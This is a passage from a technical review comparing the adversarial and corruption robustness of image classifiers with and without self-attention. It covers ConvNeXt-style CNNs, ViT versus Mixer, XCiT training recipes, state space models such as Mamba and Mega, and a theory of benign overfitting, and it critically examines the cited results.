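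The experiment can't separate the effect of self-attention from that of the rest of the transformer block. The added blocks also bring layer normalization, GELU, wide MLPs and a single grid size, and the hybrid lacks ResNet-50's later layers. The experiment tests whether a group of transformer blocks is sufficient for a gain, but doesn't show whether attention is sufficient or necessary.

The gain is also small compared with the effect of the training recipe. Adding it to the scores of ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's recipe gives the hybrid about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet. ResNet-50 trained with its best recipe scores 6.3% and 10.8% without transformer blocks.

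### A convolutional network with a transformer's layout

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) argued against the conclusion of the earlier comparison, which two of them had worked on. They pointed out that a transformer block combines several design choices and that a vision transformer also has an unusual input layer. They added these features to convolutional networks without adding attention.

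They started from four versions of ResNet with depthwise convolutions, which differ in the width of the block and the position of the convolution. Each needs about as much computation as DeiT-S, and all used DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. They then made three changes:

- Separate 16 by 16 patches replaced the overlapping filters at the input.
- Larger filters, mostly 11 by 11, replaced the 3 by 3 depthwise filters. On a 14 by 14 grid, an 11 by 11 filter can cover 62% of the positions at once.
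- Each block kept only one activation function and one normalization layer, instead of three of each.

The table adds these changes in turn to the simplest of the four networks. The mCE figures are again on the lower scale.

| Network | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | mCE | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise ResNet | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| + 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
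| + 11 by 11 filters | 79.0 | 18.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 32.4 |
| + fewer activation and normalization layers | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |

The finished network outperforms DeiT-S on all four robustness tests, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Its lead of 0.5 in mCE could be due to chance, but the other three versions also beat DeiT-S on all four tests. The four versions' mCE, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, ranged from 41.2 to 41.9. A network of this size can therefore match DeiT-S on these tests without attention.

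The starting network already matched DeiT-S on ImageNet-Sketch and nearly matched it on ImageNet-R. It trailed mainly on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and splitting the input into patches closed most of that gap. This change lowered mCE by 5.8 points, though clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The effects of the design changes overlap, so the gain measured for each depends on the order in which they are added. With the original input layer, larger filters and fewer activation and normalization layers together lowered mCE by 4.9 points.

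The patch experiment also changed more than the input layer. With 16-pixel patches, the network works on a 14 by 14 grid from the start instead of a 56 by 56 one, and Wang and colleagues added blocks to keep computation the same. Part of the gain may come from avoiding fine grids, which worsened mCE in Mao and colleagues' DeiT-Ti variants. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which keep the 56 by 56 grid, made mCE slightly worse in three of the four networks.

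Replacing the patch input layer with four convolutional layers helps to separate the two effects. These layers reach the same 14 by 14 grid in steps, through overlapping filters. In the simplest network, they raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet to 16.2%, almost as high as with patches, but lowered mCE only to 48.4. Across the four networks, the convolutional layers improved mCE by at most 1.7 points, while patches improved it by at least 4. Starting the main blocks on a coarse grid seems to help with altered textures, but robustness to corruption also needs an input layer that avoids processing fine detail in overlapping steps.

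Reducing the number of activation functions helped only when the remaining one came after the layer that widens the tokens, which is where a transformer's MLP has its only activation. In the version with its depthwise convolution at the start of the block, keeping only this activation and the first normalization layer improved mCE from 47.9 to 45.0. Keeping a different activation cut clean accuracy from 79.7% to below 69%.

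Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation experiment. With DeiT-S as the teacher, their finished networks had an mCE between 41.0 and 42.4, better than the teacher's. But the networks had done almost as well without a teacher, which confirms that the student's architecture matters more than distillation.

The design also works at a larger size, where the best of the four versions has an mCE of 35.1, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B, at almost the same clean accuracy. This comparison is less controlled because the convolutional networks used ConvNeXt's training recipe.

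*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* lists an mCE of 34.9 for one of these large networks and 42.6 for CAFormer-M36. These figures are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show that the convolutional network is far more robust. DeiT-S, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T have published results on both scales, and for each model the standard figure is about 1.28 times the lower one. On the standard scale, the convolutional network would score about 45, worse than CAFormer-M36 but better than ConvFormer-M36's 46.5.

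Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the CAFormer comparison, because a convolutional network can match a plain vision transformer on corruptions while a different convolutional network can still improve when attention is added. Measuring what attention contributes to DeiT-S itself would require replacing its attention with a large convolution and keeping its patches, MLPs and normalization.

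ImageNet-A is the main exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion. At the original resolution, DeiT-S scores 19.9% and their four convolutional networks score 11.8% to 14.0%. With images of 320 by 320 pixels, DeiT-S scores 23.6% and the convolutional networks score 19.0% to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher resolution helps because the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. This doesn't explain why DeiT-S does so much better at the original resolution, since it uses patches of the same size as the convolutional networks do.

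CAFormer's largest lead over ConvFormer was also on ImageNet-A. Attention may help a model find a small object anywhere in the image and gather evidence about it. But ImageNet-A's built-in bias against ResNet-50 may extend to other convolutional networks. Attention also isn't necessary to match DeiT-S's score, since ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, reaches 24.2% and has higher clean accuracy than DeiT-S.

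## Adversarial training with different token mixers

Comparing token mixers after adversarial training is a stricter test than comparing them after standard training. Adversarially trained networks can be tested with strong attacks at larger epsilons, and their mixers have already been trained to resist attacks. A difference between two mixers that remains under a strong attack is therefore more likely to be real.

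*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of a single attack giving a misleading measure of robustness. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of each label, raised the share of Mixer-B/16's correct predictions that survived PGD at 2/255 from 0.2% to 8.3%. But a Mixer-B/16 with label smoothing scored only 0.1% when each image had to survive a set of attacks of similar strength.

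### ViT and Mixer with the same recipe

Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and only basic augmentation. They then repeated this with half adversarial training, in which each batch holds equal numbers of clean images and images attacked by PGD at 16/255.

The score, worst-case attack robustness, is the share of the images a network classifies correctly before any attack that it still classifies correctly after every attack in the set. The set includes AutoAttack and covers three kinds of limit on the change to an image, each with a small, middle and large setting. Each colour value can change by at most 0.5/255, 2/255 or 8/255. The limits on the overall length of the change are 0.5, 2 and 8, and those on the sum of all the changes are 100, 400 and 1,600.

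All figures in the table except mCE are percentages.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Worst case, small | Worst case, middle | Worst case, large | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 66.7 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Standard | 62.6 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 73.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Half adversarial | 70.0 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 7.6 | 57.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Half adversarial | 68.3 | 32.4 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 61.6 |

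At the small setting, ViT's lead over Mixer grows from 2.4 points after standard training to 19.3 after half adversarial training. Multiplying each network's score by its clean accuracy gives the share of all images it classifies correctly in the worst case, which is 36.2% for ViT and 22.2% for Mixer. Their clean accuracies are within two points of each other, so clean accuracy can't explain this gap. This is the clearest sign so far that self-attention may have an advantage over fixed learned mixing after adversarial training.

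ViT's lead over Mixer almost disappears at the large setting. ViT-B/16 is also the larger network. The score doesn't show which kind of attack caused the failures, so Mixer might resist one kind as well as ViT does and fail against another.

The training recipe also complicates the comparison. Adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of both networks, although it usually lowers it. With the basic recipe, ViT-B/16 reaches only 66.7%, while DeiT-B, which is the same size but was trained with heavy augmentation, reaches 82%. The attacked images probably made up for some of the missing augmentation, and one network may have needed this more than the other.

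Changing the recipe and the training epsilon affected robustness as much as changing the mixer did. When Tang and colleagues used DeiT's heavier augmentation and attacked the training images at only 0.5/255, ViT-B/16 scored 75.8% at the small setting, 24 points more than before, but it scored less at the middle setting (17.9%) and almost zero at the large one. Training on attacked images alone did not converge with this augmentation, similar to what Bai and colleagues found with DeiT-S.

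Tang and colleagues also ranked 49 architectures after standard training with the basic recipe. Plain vision transformers resisted attacks best, and convolutional networks handled corruption best. Transformers usually handle corruption better than convolutional networks, and they most likely did worse here because they depend more on the augmentation that this recipe leaves out.

Swin was more robust than ViT to image corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks, which made it more like a convolutional network than like other transformers. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because Swin, like convolutional designs, uses windows and a token grid that shrinks with depth. The resemblance depends on the training recipe, since Swin was less robust than DeiT to corrupted images in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. These results also come only from standard training, so they don't show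 how windows affect an adversarially trained model.

### Attention variants and a lighter recipe

Training every network with the same recipe removes a confound, but it can also favour the network that suits the recipe. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. Adversarially trained with the recipe that DeiT made standard, XCiT-S12, a small vision transformer, scored 28.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.5% for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU. A new recipe raised XCiT's score by 13.1 points to about 41.8%, moving it from almost 7 points behind the convolutional network to about 6 points ahead.

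Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes to find the recipe. They tried all sixteen combinations of four heavy augmentations, which blend images, paste parts of one image into another, apply random distortions or erase random areas. Using none of the four gave 3.8 points more robust accuracy than using all of them, without lowering clean accuracy. The final recipe also raises epsilon gradually at the start of training and uses stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

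They attribute this to the attack used in training, which takes only a few steps to save computation. With the light recipe, these short attacks remained more effective throughout training, so the network learned from harder examples. Light augmentation isn't always best, since Singh and colleagues got strong results with heavy augmentation when they started from weights already trained on clean images.

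XCiT computes attention between channels instead of between tokens, scoring each pair of channels by comparing them over all positions, and uses small convolutions to exchange information between neighbouring tokens. CaiT keeps attention between patches but introduces the class token only in the last layers. In the 100-class experiments, XCiT was more robust than CaiT, which was more robust than DeiT. These networks differ in other ways too, but the ordering doesn't support the idea that attention between tokens is the most important part of an adversarially trained network.

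The best XCiT reached 47.6% under AutoAttack, with 73.8% clean accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the light recipe also improves DeiT, ConvNeXt and PoolFormer. PoolFormer's improvement shows that a network that mixes tokens by average pooling can benefit from better adversarial training. It doesn't show how pooling compares with attention, because the two results being compared come from different recipes on the same network.

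### State space models as token mixers

A state space model mixes tokens by reading them in order and carrying a summary, called the state, from one token to the next. If $u_k$ is the token at step $k$ and $h_k$ is the state, the model computes

$$h_k = \bar A h_{k-1} + \bar B u_k, \qquad y_k = \bar C h_k.$$

The matrix $\bar A$ determines how much of the old state survives, $\bar B$ adds the new token, and $\bar C$ reads out the result. Substituting the first equation into itself shows what the output contains:

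$$y_k = \bar C\bar B u_k + \bar C\bar A\bar B u_{k-1} + \dots + \bar C\bar A^{k-1}\bar B u_1.$$

The output is a weighted sum of the current token and all earlier ones. If the state is a single number and $\bar A = 0.9$, a token ten steps back has 35% of the current token's weight, and one fifty steps back has 0.5%. With fixed matrices, the weights are the same for every image, as in a convolution. The computation grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas self-attention computes a score for every pair.

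Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, compared five versions:

- S4 and DSS use fixed matrices and process each feature separately. They differ mainly in how they represent $\bar A$.
- S5 also uses fixed matrices, but all the features share one state.
- Mamba computes $\bar B$, $\bar C$ and the step size from each token, so its mixing depends on the image, as in self-attention. The step size controls how quickly the state changes.
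- Mega uses a moving average, a simple kind of state space model, followed by self-attention.

### Does adding attention help?

Qi and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They used each of an image's 1,024 pixels as a token instead of cutting the image into patches. The networks read the pixels as one sequence, so vertically adjacent pixels were 32 steps apart. Epsilon was 0.031, or about 8/255.

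They used PGD training, which learns only from attacked images, and TRADES, which minimizes

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The weight $\beta$, here 6, sets the balance between the two terms. The table shows accuracy in percent at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

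| Network | PGD training: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 57.7 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Mamba | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 60.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 43.7 | 37.5 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that only attention markedly improves both clean and robust accuracy. The TRADES results support this conclusion, since Mega leads on every measure and keeps 53% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46% to 50% for the others. Mega also leads in AutoAttack accuracy by about two points with two training methods that need less compute.

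With PGD training, however, Mega has the highest accuracy under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack, although the paper's text ranks it first under both. Its accuracy is 14.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a drop of 2.6 to 5.7 points for the other networks. Mega apparently learned to resist specifically the attack used in its training.

The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are worse for attention. After TRADES training with an epsilon of 0.3 of the full brightness range, all five networks had at least 98% accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack, S4, DSS and S5 kept 81% to 89%, Mamba kept 53%, and Mega, which uses attention, kept 11%. After PGD training, all five scored almost 100% under PGD and less than 1% under AutoAttack. A weak attack can therefore overstate robustness even for adversarially trained networks.

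During PGD training on CIFAR-10, Mega's accuracy under PGD on new images also declined, from a peak of 40.5% in epoch 39 to 30.7% after 180 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, a pattern Qi and colleagues call robust overfitting. Over the same period, its accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, barely changed, from 25.8% to 25.3%. Most of the resistance to PGD that Mega lost may therefore have already been ineffective against AutoAttack.

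On Tiny-ImageNet, the overfitting did reduce accuracy under the stronger attack. With PGD training, Mega's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 5.9% at its best checkpoint to 1.1% at the end, while S4, DSS and S5 finished at 3.1% to 3.2%. TRADES largely prevented the decline, and Mega finished at 4.9%. An attention model can therefore be more or less robust than models without attention, depending on the training method and when training stops.

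The five networks differ in more than their mixers. Mega's block contains a two-layer MLP with 65,536 weights, the blocks of S4 and DSS have a single linear layer with 16,384, and S5 has neither. Some of Mega's advantage, and some of S5's weakness, could come from channel processing. Giving DSS the same MLP as Mega would be a simple test of this.

### Rescaling as a substitute for attention

Qi and colleagues explain the benefit of attention by its ability to scale down errors. If an attack adds $\delta$ to the input of a model with fixed matrices, the output changes by $H\delta$, where $H$ holds the mixing weights. This change is the same for every image. They derive a lower limit on its average squared length for a sequence of $L$ tokens,

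$$\mu^2 c_1\sum_{j=1}^{L}|\lambda_{\min}|^{\,j-1}(\bar C\bar B)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average perturbation, $c_1$ is a positive constant and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the eigenvalue of $\bar A$ closest to zero. They argue that adversarial training can't push the error below this limit, whereas attention can rescale the output for each image.

The limit is weaker than it looks. It is zero if the attack brightens some pixels as much as it darkens others, because $\mu$ is then zero. The optimizer can also lower the limit during training by making $\bar B$ or $\bar C$ smaller, since these matrices are fixed only after training.

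For Mamba, they argue that the error can become almost infinite when the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero, because $\bar B$ contains the inverse of $\Delta A$, where $A$ is the matrix from which the model computes $\bar A$. But another factor shrinks just as fast. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\bar B=\frac{e^{\Delta a}-1}{\Delta a}\,\Delta b,$$

which approaches $\Delta b$, and therefore zero. A tiny step makes Mamba nearly ignore a token, so the formula does not predict an explosion.

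They also measured how much the features of clean and attacked images differed before and after each component. The difference grew in the state space part of every network, by more than 40 times in Mamba after TRADES training. It shrank in the linear layers, and most of all in attention. After PGD training, attention removed over 90% of the difference on training images but only about 60% on test images, which is the main evidence that attention causes the overfitting. However, these measures depend partly on the size of the features, so a component that only makes all its outputs smaller can appear to remove errors.

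The most informative experiment replaces attention with a much simpler operation, called adaptive scaling. After the state space model produces $y_k$, the network computes

$$\sigma(L_1(y_k))\odot y_k+\sigma(L_2(y_k)),$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are learned linear maps and $\sigma$ is an activation function. The first term rescales each feature of the token, and the second shifts it. Each token uses only its own contents, so this is channel processing and mixes nothing between tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10. Tanh limits the scaling factors to between −1 and 1, while ReLU sets no upper limit.

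| Network | PGD training: clean | AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 30.9 | 63.9 | 30.6 |
| S4, scaling with tanh | 70.4 | 33.6 | 67.0 | 34.0 |
| DSS | 64.9 | 31.7 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| DSS, scaling with tanh | 69.5 | 33.9 | 69.2 | 36.8 |
| DSS, scaling with ReLU | 70.4 | 28.5 | 69.4 | 37.6 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 37.5 |

With TRADES, DSS with ReLU scaling matches Mega under AutoAttack. With PGD training, the tanh versions beat Mega by about eight points. Self-attention is therefore not necessary for the gain in these small networks. The extra 32,768 weights per block may explain part of the gain, but the result resembles the one for FANs, where rescaling channels gave most of the benefit of attention between channels.

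With PGD training, ReLU scaling raised DSS's accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.2 points. Mega also does well under PGD and poorly under AutoAttack, so this problem isn't specific to attention either.

### VMamba with and without adversarial training

Studies of larger state space models report more favourable results, but mostly after standard training. VMamba adapts Mamba to images by scanning the grid of patches along rows and columns in both directions, and it shrinks the grid in stages as Swin does. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked VMamba and Swin with five-step PGD at 1/255. They then repeated the attack on VMamba while blocking the gradient through the model's step size $\Delta$. The table shows accuracy in percent.

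| Size | Swin, full gradient | VMamba, full gradient | VMamba, gradient through Δ blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 7.3 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| Small | 18.3 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Base | 21.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 |

With the full gradient, VMamba leads by 12 to 21 points. The last column is better explained by ordinary PGD overestimating the larger models' robustness, since an attacker can always ignore part of the gradient if that makes the attack stronger. Du and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that $\Delta$ defends these models. If we use the lower of the two figures for VMamba, its lead is 21.0 points at the tiny size, 9.5 at the small and only 1.6 at the base. A better attack might lower Swin's accuracy too.

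Blocking the gradient through $A$ changed nothing. VMamba learns $A$ during training and does not compute it from the image, so no gradient passes from the loss to the pixels through $A$, and blocking it could not have affected the attack. Du and colleagues instead take the result to mean that PGD can't estimate this gradient.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) used a larger epsilon of 8/255 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. Under FGSM, VMamba-T had 42.9% accuracy and Swin-T had 28.9%, but at the base size Swin had 54.8% and VMamba had 51.2%. Under 20-step PGD, every network had nearly 0% accuracy.

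Malik and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further with TRADES at 8/255. On the larger images of Imagenette, the tiny state space model had the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, closely followed by Swin-T, and ViT-T was the least robust. On CIFAR-10, ViT did better than the state space model. CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images give far fewer patches, so the best mixer may depend on sequence length. They did not use AutoAttack for this comparison, which matters because Mega's results under PGD and AutoAttack were so different.

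### A theory of harmless overfitting

A network can overfit and still be robust. In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen in an adversarially trained transformer, though their proof uses a simple model of images and a much simplified network.

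Each of their images has $M$ patches. One contains a signal, which is the vector $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the class, and the rest contain random noise that says nothing about the class. The two signals have the same length $\|\mu\|$ and are at right angles to each other. The network is one attention layer followed by an average over tokens and a fixed linear classifier:

$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(x_l^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}\right)XW_Vw_O.$$

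The model has no separate MLP, residual connections, normalization or positional embedding. The attacker may move each patch by up to $\tau$. The proof also assumes very long patch vectors, small initial weights, a small learning rate and a number of patches that stays fixed as the rest of the problem grows.

The result depends on the number of training images $N$ and the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each of the $d$ entries of a patch. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ranges of attack strength:

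- If $\tau$ is small compared with $\|\mu\|$, attention learns to favour the signal patch, almost as in standard training. Overfitting is harmless if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above some constant.
- If $\tau$ is moderate, the attacks cancel what attention would have learned. Every patch keeps a weight close to $1/M$, and the network becomes a linear model. Overfitting can still be harmless, but the signal has to be stronger, and training takes about $M$ times as long.
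- If $\tau$ is at least $\|\mu\|$, every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two ranges, the robust error on new images is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The guarantee can't hold all the way up to $\tau=\|\mu\|$, however. The point halfway between the two signals is only about $0.71\|\mu\|$ from each, so an attacker with that much freedom can make images of the two classes identical.

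The moderate range matters most for the choice of mixer, because attention that gives every patch the same weight is average pooling over the whole image. With 16 patches, the signal then gets about 6% of the weight instead of most of it. In this model, attention helps against small attacks by learning to give the signal most of the weight, and stops helping when attacks are strong enough to prevent that learning.

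Experiments on artificial data, with at most 22 training images, produced the predicted boundary between harmless and harmful overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to control the signal-to-noise ratio. Mega's overfitting doesn't contradict the theory, because ordinary photographs may not meet its conditions. In a photograph of a dog, for example, many patches contain useful evidence, and the background often helps identify the class.

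The theory suggests that attention's advantage over uniform mixing should shrink as the training epsilon grows. ViT's lead over Mixer also shrank at larger epsilons in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but they varied epsilon only in the test attacks, and Mixer's learned weights aren't uniform. A direct test would train two versions of the same transformer at each of several epsilons, one with attention and one with equal weights for all patches, and attack them all with AutoAttack.
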